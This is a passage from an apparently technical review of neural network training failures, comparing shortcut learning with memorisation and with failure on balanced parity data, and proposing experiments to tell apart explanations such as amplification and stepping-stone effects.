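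| Gradients | Conflicting examples' gradient about nine times as large | Similar in size | Both vanish on the training set |
| Known remedy | Balancing, in a third of runs | Imbalance, or a narrower range of integers | A loss that evens out the margins |

The one-layer transformer is a clear case of shortcut learning if 90% on the in-distribution test counts as nearly passing. Balancing the training data also helped, as expected for shortcut learning, but in only ten of 30 runs.

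The two-layer transformer matches failure under balanced training data on the four criteria that have results. A network that has learned neither the shortcut nor the core rule should score about 50% on both groups, but this is an inference for these networks. Without their training accuracy, it is also unclear whether they memorised the training examples or never fitted them.

The linear model belongs in both categories, because it uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions through their noise. On a new conflicting example, the weights it learned from that noise add a random amount to the margin. This sometimes outweighs the shortcut, so the model gets about 30% of these examples right instead of none. If memorised noise had more influence, accuracy on conflicting examples would move closer to 50%, and a model that relies on a shortcut and memorises heavily could look as if it were guessing.

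### Memorised exceptions

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, studied how memorisation affects shortcut learning. They adapted the data of Puli and colleagues, kept r at 0.9 and trained models with and without the noise dimensions. Without noise, the model learned the shortcut first, but its errors on conflicting examples then moved the decision boundary until it relied on the core feature. With noise, the model memorised the conflicting examples instead. The training loss approached zero, so no errors were left to move the boundary and the model kept using the shortcut.

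They conclude that the correlation does not always cause poor generalisation on its own, but it does when combined with memorisation. They also prove both outcomes for a linear model in the limit of a very large training set. The theorem requires r to be above 0.501, so it doesn't cover balanced data.

A shortcut can cause failure within a limited training time even without memorisation. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR networks couldn't memorise their examples, yet the shortcut still delayed their learning of the core rule. Memorisation can make such a delay permanent by removing the errors from which the network would eventually have learned the core rule.

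In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for memorised exceptions in a network trained on real photographs. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on a large image collection, on Waterbirds and then switched off one to three of its *channels*, the feature maps that its layers produce. They chose the channels with the largest gradients or weights.

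Switching off these few channels changed training accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on birds in front of the wrong background, but by at most 2 points on the others. Test accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background stayed fairly stable. This contrast is the study's best evidence for memorisation, because switching off a channel that represented a general feature should also change accuracy on new pictures.

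But the network had memorised only some of the exceptions. The table shows its accuracy before any channels were switched off.

| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |

In the test, the network did 61 points worse on landbirds in front of water than on landbirds in front of land. The gap was already 50 points in training, so memorisation can explain only a small part of it. This network's failure is closer to plain shortcut learning than the failure of Puli and colleagues' linear model, which classified every training example correctly.

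You and colleagues then trained the network further so that it would produce similar representations with and without the selected channels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 17 points on Waterbirds and 11 on CelebA. They take this as evidence that memorisation contributes to poor performance on small groups. However, the extra training also put more emphasis on difficult examples, which they describe as implicit rebalancing. It also used squared error, which, like the margin-control losses, penalises margins that are too large. The version with the standard loss improved worst-group accuracy too, but by less. The gains therefore don't show how much harm memorisation had done.

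Bayat and colleagues' method has the same problem. It increases the loss on examples that another network gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. Without using group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 54.3% to 89.9% on CelebA, but by only about one point on CivilComments. Many of the examples whose loss it increases are probably conflicting ones, so it also rebalances the data to some extent.

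Bayat and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They estimated how much a network's prediction for a training example depends on having that example in the training set. For a network trained on Waterbirds in the standard way, the estimated dependence was greater for birds in front of the wrong background. Their own training method reduced the dependence and made it similar across groups. So memorisation and shortcut learning seem to occur together in real networks as well as in simulations, although their relative importance varies.

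### The case for one phenomenon

Gradient descent changes the parameters in whatever way reduces the training loss fastest, whether or not that leads towards the core rule. At r = 0.9, the shortcut provides the strongest early signal. On balanced parity data, no partial version of the rule gives a useful signal, so the strongest signals may be chance patterns in individual examples. In either setting, a network can reduce the loss without learning the core rule, and the errors that could have led it to learn that rule may then disappear.

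Bayat and colleagues argue that harmless and harmful memorisation come from the same learning dynamics, because training does not distinguish between features that carry over to new data and features that do not. The difference appears only when someone tests the model on new examples.

Davies and colleagues offer a more formal account based on learning speed. They treat a network as a collection of patterns, each of which can classify some of the training examples. The probability that pattern i classifies a training example correctly after training time t is

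p_i(t) = γ_i / (1 + e^(−α_i(t − b_i))),

where α_i is the pattern's learning speed, b_i is the time at which it is halfway to its maximum, and γ_i is that maximum. A separate number describes how well each pattern works on new data.

They use three patterns: a fast heuristic, a slightly slower pattern that fits the training examples but generalises poorly, and a slow pattern that generalises well and eventually takes over. These patterns produce grokking with some maximum values and, with others, *double descent*, in which test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again.

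This account can be extended to the two failures, although Davies and colleagues don't do this. The shortcut would be a fast pattern that can classify a fraction r of the training examples, memorisation would be a slower pattern that can classify all of them, and the core rule would be the slowest. At r = 0.9, the shortcut and memorisation would fit the data before the core rule had developed. On balanced data, memorisation alone could fit the data before then. Both failures would then have the same cause, because in each case something else fits the training data before the core rule does.

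The extension has trouble explaining Chou and Hoang's main result, that two-layer transformers did much worse without the shortcut. In the formula, each pattern develops at its own speed, regardless of the others. Removing the shortcut should therefore not affect the core rule's progress, and balanced data should be no worse than imbalanced data. To fit the result, the extension would have to let a shortcut speed up learning of the core rule. It would also have to explain why shortcuts slowed that learning in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. A theory with enough adjustable speeds could fit both results, but it would not have predicted either.

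In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) compare how quickly a network's internal representation improves and how quickly its output layer fits the training examples. To separate the two, they train a new output layer on the existing representation and compare its test accuracy with the original network's. If the new layer does better, the original one isn't making full use of the representation.

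They applied this and related measures to several tasks that produce grokking, including the parity of three bits out of 40. The representation improved gradually from early in training, but the output layer fitted the training examples before the representation was good enough to generalise. Something similar could happen when a network fails on balanced data. But this study concerns grokking and double descent, so it doesn't show that the same explanation applies to shortcuts.

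Similar accuracy curves can come from different processes, which is a reason for caution about treating failures that look alike as one phenomenon. An earlier study had reported apparent grokking on handwritten digits, but Chou and colleagues found that its unusual training settings had first made the representation worse. The delayed improvement therefore did not have the same cause as in the arithmetic tasks.

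### The case for two phenomena

The two failures can be told apart by whether the shortcut predicts the network's errors. Someone who knows the shortcut can predict nearly every answer that a trapped network will give, including the wrong ones. Knowing the shortcut doesn't help predict the errors that a network makes on new examples if it has only memorised its training set. The difference matters in practice because a trapped network is reliable as long as the shortcut holds, whereas a network that has only memorised is unreliable on all new data.

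The two failures also differ in internal structure, since Chou and Hoang found a strong shortcut circuit in the trapped networks but not in the two-layer networks trained on balanced data. The remedies are opposite too, because balancing the data helped some one-layer, one-head networks but caused the failure in two-layer ones.

The six criteria partly depend on one another. A network can't gain an advantage from a shortcut that is right half the time, so a failure on balanced data will rarely show signs of reliance on that shortcut. Whether the shortcut predicts the label in the training set largely determines the expected gradient ratio and how far accuracy on conflicting examples falls below chance. Agreement among these three criteria is therefore almost a single piece of evidence. The network's internal structure and its response to remedies are better tests because they depend more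 on what it has learned.

### Cause, symptom and remedy

Chou and Hoang's description illustrates why the number of phenomena depends on how they are classified. They call the failure of two-layer networks on balanced data a "qualitatively different failure mode", but they also write that these networks fail for the same reason as the less capable ones. They argue that in both cases the conditions for reorganising the attention circuit do not arise. The two descriptions are compatible because the first is about symptoms and the second is about a proposed cause.

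Whether the two failures share a cause depends on how generally the cause is described. If the cause is that training reduced the loss without finding the core rule, there is one phenomenon. But this description also covers ordinary overfitting and many other failures, so it explains little about either case. If the description must include what training found instead, a predictive shortcut differs from memorisation, and both differ from a search that makes no progress. Under this narrower description, the linear model of Puli and colleagues has two causes of failure at once.

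Whether symptoms can separate the two failures depends on what is measured. The failures can look the same in training accuracy, but they usually differ when agreeing and conflicting examples are scored separately. There is also no agreed definition for deciding which symptoms should count. Li and colleagues, who study shortcuts using evolutionary game theory, note that researchers still lack a unified, formal definition of a shortcut feature.

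Classifying failures by remedy produces more than two groups. Some cases of shortcut learning respond to a different loss, while others may need more conflicting examples. On balanced data, some networks need more examples and others need only longer training, as Paren's transformers illustrate. This classification is the most useful one for fixing a model, but the remedy that works, and therefore the grouping, may change with the architecture or optimiser.

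### Where underspecification fits

The related concept of underspecification applies on both sides of this division. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do equally well on an in-distribution test. These models may behave very differently on data from other distributions, and which one training returns can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. The stars and moons are an example, since either shape or location is enough to classify every in-distribution picture correctly.

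D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with *structural* failures, in which the most accurate model for the training distribution has to use the shortcut. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The doctors may have known something that the photograph didn't show, so the marks could improve the diagnosis even if the network read the lesion itself perfectly. In practice, the network would have to work without the marks. Li's classifier with a noisy core feature fails in the same way.

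This classification is based on cause, but D'Amour and colleagues also describe a way to test for it. They retrain a model with different random seeds and run each version through *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to check a particular behaviour. If the models do equally well in distribution but differ widely on the stress tests, the training procedure is underspecified. If they all get worse by a similar amount, the failure is more likely to be structural. They found signs of underspecification in every application they examined, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

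Many cases of shortcut learning fit neither category exactly. In Waterbirds, a model that uses only the background misclassifies about 5% of in-distribution pictures, so it isn't equivalent to one that recognises the birds. The most accurate model also doesn't have to use the background. The linear model of Puli and colleagues is similar, because it scores about 84% in distribution, while a model that used the core feature would score 100%.

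Failure under balance is even further from underspecification. A network that has memorised its training examples and one that has learned the core rule may have the same training accuracy, but their in-distribution test accuracy differs. Variation between seeds is not enough to diagnose underspecification, because the seeds may also differ in distribution. At r = 0.9, only some of Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks learned the core rule, but a network trapped on the shortcut would score about ten points lower in distribution than one that had learned the rule.

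The size of this difference depends on r. At r = 0.999, a model that follows the shortcut scores 99.9%, and an ordinary test could hardly distinguish it from one that has learned the core rule. In practice, shortcut learning then becomes underspecification. On balanced data, the same model scores 50%, so the test can easily rule out the shortcut even if training fails to find the core rule.

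## Which experiments could show why training fails under balance?

At least four explanations could account for the failure of Chou and Hoang's two-layer transformers on balanced data:

- *Amplification.* Neither agreeing nor conflicting examples come to dominate the gradient, so nothing makes the attention heads reorganise. This is the view of Chou and Hoang.
- *Sample size.* The training set is too small, so the networks memorise it.
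- *Stepping stone.* Using the shortcut requires a network to learn which integers are even, and the core rule requires the same knowledge. Balanced data offer no easy way to acquire it.
- *Training procedure.* The networks would learn the rule with more steps or a different optimiser.

The stepping-stone, sample-size and training-procedure explanations are inferences from the design of Chou and Hoang's experiment and from related work. Chou and Hoang do not propose any of them.

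Amplification and the stepping stone would explain how imbalance helps. A small sample or a short training run could explain the failure at r = 0.5, but not why networks did better at r = 0.9 with the same number of examples and steps. More than one of the four explanations could therefore be true. For example, a sample that is too small at r = 0.5 might be large enough at r = 0.9 because a network that has already learned which integers are even needs fewer examples.

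### What a shortcut can teach

The stepping-stone idea is easiest to examine in the task where the first integer is the shortcut. If each even integer is coded as +1 and each odd one as −1, the label is the product of five bits. The first bit's correlation with the label is 2r − 1, which is 0.8 at r = 0.9, 0.4 at r = 0.7 and zero at r = 0.5. Every other bit has zero correlation with the label at any r. The product of the label and the second bit, for example, averages zero because it still contains the first bit, which is equally often +1 and −1 whatever the other bits are.

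One correlated bit helps less than the biases in earlier parity experiments. In Daniely and Malach's dataset, every relevant bit correlates with the label. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* reports that a one-layer transformer can also solve parity on data of this kind. In the first-integer task, a network that has learned the first bit still needs the product of the other four, and no smaller combination of those four helps it predict the label. If the transformers received bits as input, learning the shortcut would not help them learn the rest of the rule.

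But they receive 20 different symbols. A transformer normally uses the same *embedding*, or list of numbers, for a symbol wherever it appears, so what it learns about a 7 in first position could help with a 7 in fourth position. Each integer comes first in about 819 of the 16,384 training sequences. At r = 0.9, its parity matches the label in about 737 of these and differs in about 82. On balanced data, each count is about 410, give or take 14.

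The largest-integer shortcut trains parity much less evenly across the integers than the first-integer shortcut does. The largest integer is 19 in about 3,700 training sequences, 9 in about 210, and between 0 and 4 in about 16. If the stepping-stone explanation is right, the largest-integer shortcut should help less.

The results mostly fit the stepping-stone explanation. At r = 0.7, two-layer networks succeeded in 36 of 60 runs with the first-integer shortcut and 21 of 60 with the largest-integer one. At r = 0.9, the counts were 43 and 39. In the three-class tasks at r = 0.50, they were 51 and 5. Chou and Hoang suggest that the count of 5 comes from a harder sum and a noisier shortcut. The sum is the same with both shortcuts, so it can't explain the gap between them, but a noisier shortcut could. Measuring parity encoding separately for each integer would test the stepping-stone explanation,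 which predicts that networks trained with the largest-integer shortcut learn the parity of large integers first.

### What amplification can add

By Qiu and colleagues' formula, a fully learned shortcut at r = 0.9 reduces the total push towards the core rule to 0.36 of its normal strength. AdamW can compensate by taking larger steps, but it can't remove the random variation between batches. Relative to the typical influence of a single example, the push towards the core rule is 2√(r(1 − r)) times its normal value, which is 0.6 at r = 0.9. A network that has learned only the shortcut therefore gets a weaker signal about the core rule than an untrained network gets from balanced data. If it is still more likely to learn the rule, the reason is probably that learning the shortcut changed its parameters in a way that helps. This calculation ignores memorisation and assumes that the network's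 output depends only on the shortcut.

The measured gradient ratios don't track success closely either. At r = 0.9, conflicting examples had gradients 8.8 times as large as agreeing ones in one-layer, one-head networks, which succeeded in none of 30 runs, and 10.6 times as large in one-layer, two-head networks, which succeeded in one of 30. Two-layer networks with one head per layer had a higher average ratio than those with two heads (26.7, with a median of 12.1, against 16.8) but fewer successes (16 against 23). However, all of these ratios come from the end of training.

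### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the outcome that each explanation predicts for two-layer networks if it is the only true one. The explanations based on sample size and training procedure make no prediction for several tests because they don't explain the added effect of imbalance.

| Test | Amplification | Sample size | Stepping stone | Training procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
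| 20 times as much balanced data, same number of steps | Failure | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Same balanced data, 20 times as many steps | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success |
| Same balanced data, other optimisers | Failure | Failure | Failure | Success with some |
| Shortcut on a separate kind of symbol, r = 0.9 | Success | No prediction | Failure | No prediction |
| Embeddings that encode parity, balanced data | Failure | Success | Success | No prediction |
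| Balanced data, 9:1 weights by shortcut group | Success | No prediction | Success | No prediction |
| Balanced data, 9:1 weights on a random group | Success, if any imbalance is enough | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| r = 0.9 until the network uses the shortcut, then r = 0.5 | Mostly failure | No prediction | Success | No prediction |
| Shortcut head switched off during training at r = 0.9 | Fewer or later successes | No prediction | Little change | No prediction |

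### More data and longer training

The training set covered about 0.5% of the possible sequences in the main task. It probably covered about 10% in the easier task with integers from 0 to 10, where balanced training usually worked for two-layer networks.

In principle, 0.5% is enough. An algorithm given the form of the rule would have only 20 unknowns, the parity of each integer, and could solve for them from a few dozen examples. Networks usually need many more. When Paren increased the number of training steps in proportion to the data, transformers learned parities on inputs of up to 14 bits from 2,400 examples (15% of the possible inputs) and up to 20 bits from 240,000 (23%). Feedforward networks learned parities on 22 bits from about 2% of the possible inputs.

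Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found a sharp threshold in the amount of training data that a transformer with about 12,000 parameters needed. The task was to give the last digit of a·b + c·d, where a, b, c and d are digits. Training on 2,000 of the 10,000 possible inputs succeeded with four of ten seeds, and training on 3,000 succeeded with all ten. When the task was to give the remainder after dividing by eight, 2,000 examples were enough for every seed. Tasks with fewer possible answers mostly needed less data, so a parity task, which has only two, may have a much lower threshold.

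Coverage of 0.5% is sometimes enough, since ten of Chou and Hoang's 30 one-layer, one-head networks learned the rule from balanced data in the largest-integer task. But a larger network may memorise the same data more easily.

The easiest test is to repeat the balanced runs and record training accuracy. If it is near 100%, the networks have memorised the examples. If it is near 50%, they haven't fitted them, and more data alone is unlikely to help.

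The gradient measurements already provide some evidence of memorisation. A network that assigns equal probability to both answers for every sequence gets nearly opposite gradients from the two groups, because agreeing examples push it towards the shortcut and conflicting ones push it away. In the two-layer, two-head networks, the cosine similarity between the two groups' gradients was close to −1 early in training but ended at 0.12. This rise would be expected if the network made confident mistakes on new sequences, since lower confidence would reduce its loss on both groups.

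The next step is to train on 327,680 balanced examples, 20 times as many, which would cover about 10% of the sequences. One group of networks should train for the original 60,000 steps, which would now be 750 passes through the data instead of 15,000. A second group should train for 1.2 million steps, which would keep the number of passes at 15,000. Both groups are necessary because transformers can learn more slowly with more data. Paren's transformers reached 90% training accuracy on 24,000 examples of a 22-bit task but only 77% on 240,000, even with ten times as many steps. A third group should train on the original 16,384 examples for 1.2 million steps, to show the effect of extra steps without extra data.

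That control matters because networks often learn more slowly with less data rather than failing to learn. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) shows networks that generalise in modular arithmetic after training on 33%, 31% or 30% of the possible inputs, but take longer with less data. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the inputs because networks trained on larger shares generalised without the delay it studied.

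A smaller experiment could separate the effect of the amount of data from that of the rule's simplicity. With integers from 0 to 10, about 825 examples would give the same 0.5% coverage as in the main task. If balanced training still succeeds, having fewer symbols to sort probably matters more than coverage. A range from 0 to 9 would be better, because exactly half of its integers are even. The choice of range may also affect the result. In Ootani's experiments, with 30% of inputs in training, no network learned the remainder of a·b + c after division by five, but all ten learned it for division by six. Ootani attributes the difference to five dividing the range of ten digits evenly.

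### Other optimisers

Weight decay is an obvious setting to vary. When Ootani trained the small transformer to add two digits and give the last digit of the sum, it succeeded in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. Chou and Hoang tried only 0.1 and 0.4, and their two-layer networks succeeded on balanced parity data in 3 of 120 runs at 0.1 and 5 of 120 at 0.4. Increasing weight decay therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem, but values below 0.1 might.

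Varying AdamW's learning rate and the initial size of the later layers' weights would be a more useful test than using plain stochastic gradient descent. Paren avoided plain stochastic gradient descent because it often does badly on parity, so its failure would reveal little about the data. Liu and colleagues trace the faster learning on small datasets to chance correlations that quickly enlarge an output layer with small initial weights. For N examples, such correlations are of the order of 1/√N, or about 0.008 for 16,384 examples, compared with 0.8 for the first-integer shortcut at r = 0.9. The shortcut could therefore enlarge the later layers' weights much faster. If starting with larger weights in those layers is enough to make balanced training succeed, the network doesn't need a shortcut to learn parity.

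Numerical precision is another possible cause. According to Ootani, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* found that, without regularisation, rounding errors in a network's output probabilities can stop it from generalising after it has fitted the training data. Repeating some balanced runs at higher precision would show whether that happens here.

### A shortcut on a separate kind of symbol

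An experiment can separate amplification from the stepping stone by changing what the shortcut teaches while keeping r the same. One version puts an extra integer before the five integers, uses its parity as the shortcut and leaves it out of the sum. Learning this shortcut still teaches the network which integers are even. Another version replaces the extra integer with one of twenty letters, ten indicating an even sum and ten an odd one, with 90% accuracy. Learning what the letters mean teaches the network nothing about integers.

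Amplification predicts that both versions help compared with the same inputs at r = 0.5, whereas the stepping-stone explanation predicts that only the extra integer helps. The balanced control must also contain the extra symbol, because longer inputs alone can make a task harder.

Qiu and colleagues trained feedforward networks on new examples at every step and found that stronger correlations with a separate shortcut never helped and often slowed learning.

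Paren tested transformers trained with AdamW on 8,000 repeated examples, which is closer to Chou and Hoang's design. Each input contained one fully predictive parity and five weak shortcuts on other bits, each right 60% of the time. With shortcuts of four or six bits, the transformers struggled to use the predictive parity once it spanned ten bits. With two-bit shortcuts, they failed only once it spanned 14. When the input contained only the parity, they had reliably learned it on 16 bits from the same number of examples, in a tenth of the steps. So adding five correlated features computed from separate bits did not help and may have done harm. However, Paren didn't train on inputs of the same length with shortcuts that were right only 50% of the time, so the longer inputs could also explain the difference.

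### Embeddings that already encode parity

A more direct test is to start the network with the information it might have learned from the shortcut. The experimenter could train a small network to tell even integers from odd ones, copy its embeddings into a two-layer transformer and train that transformer on balanced data. The control would use embeddings from a network trained to sort the integers into two arbitrary sets of ten. These embeddings would have a similar size and structure but contain no information about parity.

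Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, did something similar for other tasks. They trained a smaller, weaker model until it did somewhat better than chance, then used its input embeddings to initialise a larger one. The larger model, whether a feedforward network or a transformer, generalised without the usual delay. Because the embeddings came from a model trained on the same task, the result doesn't show which information in them was important.

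If parity embeddings make balanced training succeed, that would be strong evidence against amplification, because the data would still be balanced. But it would not show whether training had failed for lack of a stepping stone or for lack of data, because a network that uses only parity has 32 distinct inputs, and each appears about 512 times in the training set.

In Ootani's experiments, a single network trained on 160 examples of a·b + c·d failed with all ten seeds. Two networks, one trained on 80 multiplications and the other on 80 additions, succeeded with all ten when combined, at a weight decay of 0.1. Showing the intermediate results to a single network trained on the same 160 full problems didn't help. Ootani concludes that the pair succeeded because 80 examples cover 80% of the possible multiplications or additions, whereas 160 cover only 1.6% of the full problems. A shortcut could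 have a similar effect, because learning the parity of one integer involves only 20 possible inputs.

### Loss weights on balanced data

Suppose each agreeing example in a balanced training set has a weight of 1.8 and each conflicting one a weight of 0.2. The average weight is still 1, and agreeing examples make up 90% of the total weight, so the expected loss is the same as at r = 0.9, but the set contains 8,192 distinct conflicting examples instead of about 1,640.

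Amplification and the stepping stone both predict success, so this experiment can't distinguish between them. It can show whether the correlation in the loss is enough for training to succeed. If the weighted networks fail while networks trained at r = 0.9 succeed, the benefit must depend on something else, such as how often the network is trained on each example.

A second set of runs would use the same weights but assign the larger ones to a random half of the examples. Some examples would then dominate the gradient, but the shortcut would still be uninformative. The stepping-stone explanation predicts no benefit. Amplification predicts a benefit only if any lasting imbalance between gradients is enough. Chou and Hoang's version requires more, because in their account the network gets the minority wrong by following the shortcut.

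Random weights also make the training set behave like a smaller one of about 10,000 equally weighted examples. According to Liu and colleagues' results, this could speed up learning slightly. A third set of runs with 10,000 balanced examples and equal weights would control for this effect.

### Changing the ratio during training

Another experiment would train the network at r = 0.9 until it follows the shortcut, then switch to balanced data. If the shortcut has taught the network to recognise parity, this should still help after the switch. Amplification predicts that any benefit will be short-lived. Just after the switch, the network confidently misclassifies half of the examples, so they have larger gradients than the rest, but this difference disappears as the network unlearns the shortcut.

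Changing the training set would also introduce thousands of new conflicting examples. A better experiment would keep one balanced set and change the example weights from 9:1 to 1:1, so that the network trains on the same examples throughout. Networks trained with constant weights of 9:1 or 1:1 would serve as controls.

Related curricula have worked for parity. Cornacchia and Mossel trained on biased bits before uniform ones and also tried changing the bias gradually, which would be easy to copy here. Paren trained transformers on a tenth of an 80,000-example dataset before using all of it. Of the three schedules tested, the best spent 90% of training time on that tenth. Neither curriculum involved a shortcut, so these results show that data order can matter but not why it would matter in this case.

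The clearest version would reset everything except the embeddings when training switches to balanced data. If the network still learns the rule, amplification can't be the reason, because the reset removed the shortcut circuit. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the network could have stored parity in the attention weights that read the embeddings and left the embeddings almost unchanged. This is possible in Chou and Hoang's networks, where each embedding contains 64 numbers, enough to give 20 symbols independent directions. A second version should therefore keep those attention weights too.

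### Removing the shortcut circuit

Chou and Hoang switched off attention in finished networks, but testing for a causal role would require switching it off during training. Their networks with two heads per layer are good candidates for this experiment. In two-layer networks at r = 0.9, a robust head first appeared after an average of 960 epochs with two heads per layer, compared with 3,226 with one. Chou and Hoang suggest that one head takes over the shortcut early, which concentrates the signal from conflicting examples on another.

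After a few hundred epochs, an experimenter could find the head that carries the shortcut, switch it off and continue training at r = 0.9. If Chou and Hoang are right, the other heads should lose the concentrated signal, and the core rule should appear later or less often. If the network has already learned parity and no longer needs the shortcut, switching off the head should make little difference. Switching off a different head in the same layer would control for the loss of capacity.

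The network may rebuild the shortcut in another head, so the experimenter needs to keep measuring accuracy on both groups. If accuracy on conflicting examples soon falls back to zero, the intervention has failed to remove the shortcut, and the run doesn't test either explanation.

### How many seeds are enough?

With no successes in 30 runs, the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/30), or about 12%. Lowering the upper limit to 5% would take 72 runs without a success, and 1% would take 367.

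Comparing two settings requires fewer runs if the effect is large. With 30 seeds in each, six successes against none is the smallest difference that reaches the usual 5% significance level. A remedy that works 30% of the time would produce at least six successes in about 92% of such experiments. One that works 20% of the time would reach six in only 57% of them, but in 99% with 60 seeds per setting. Chou and Hoang needed about seven hours on specialised hardware for every ten seeds, so 60 seeds would take about 42 hours. Training those seeds for 20 times as many steps would take about five weeks.

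Experiments should also compare success rates rather than individual seeds. Ootani ran 100 seeds on both a CPU and a GPU, with identical data, batch order and initial weights. Tiny rounding differences changed the result for 19 seeds, yet the totals were almost the same, at 86 and 85 successes. Someone who looked at only one of those 19 seeds could have concluded that the hardware affected how often training succeeds.

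Chou and Hoang's largest-integer and first-integer parity tasks are practically the same on balanced data, because neither shortcut carries any information and the core rule is identical. Yet across all network sizes and both weight decays, 23 of 240 runs succeeded in one task and 4 of 240 in the other. Chance differences between independent runs would rarely produce such a gap. All seeds in a setting may have shared one training set, in which case an accidental property of that set could have affected every run. New experiments should therefore draw a new training set for each seed. The finding that two-layer networks fail looks more reliable than this gap might suggest, because they failed at the null ratio in all four tasks, with only 4 successes in 240 runs at the lower weight decay.

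### Images and text

The most direct way to extend these tests to images would be to replace each integer with a picture of a handwritten digit. The label would be the parity of the sum of five digits, and the shortcut could be either the parity of the first digit or the colour of the background. Only the first-digit shortcut requires the network to recognise digits. A network pretrained to recognise digits would take the place of the transformer with parity embeddings.

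In a text version, each input could be five short film reviews, with the label depending on whether the number of positive reviews is even. The sentiment of the first review would be a shortcut that shares features with the core rule, while a style such as slang would be a shortcut that doesn't. A pretrained language model already represents sentiment, so if the stepping-stone explanation is right, it should benefit much less from imbalance than a model trained from scratch.

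Qiu and colleagues have run part of the image experiment. They joined photographs of cars or trucks to images of the digits 0 or 1. The vehicle was the core feature and the digit was the shortcut. They found learning patterns similar to those in their Boolean tasks. Because the two features occupy separate parts of the picture, their experiment corresponds to the test with letters rather than the one with an extra integer.

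In more natural tasks, experimenters would first need to establish whether balanced training fails at all. They could generate Waterbirds pictures at several ratios, keep the number of pictures constant and train networks from random weights. Balanced training may not fail, since rebalancing helped Müller and Berens's networks, which also started from random weights.
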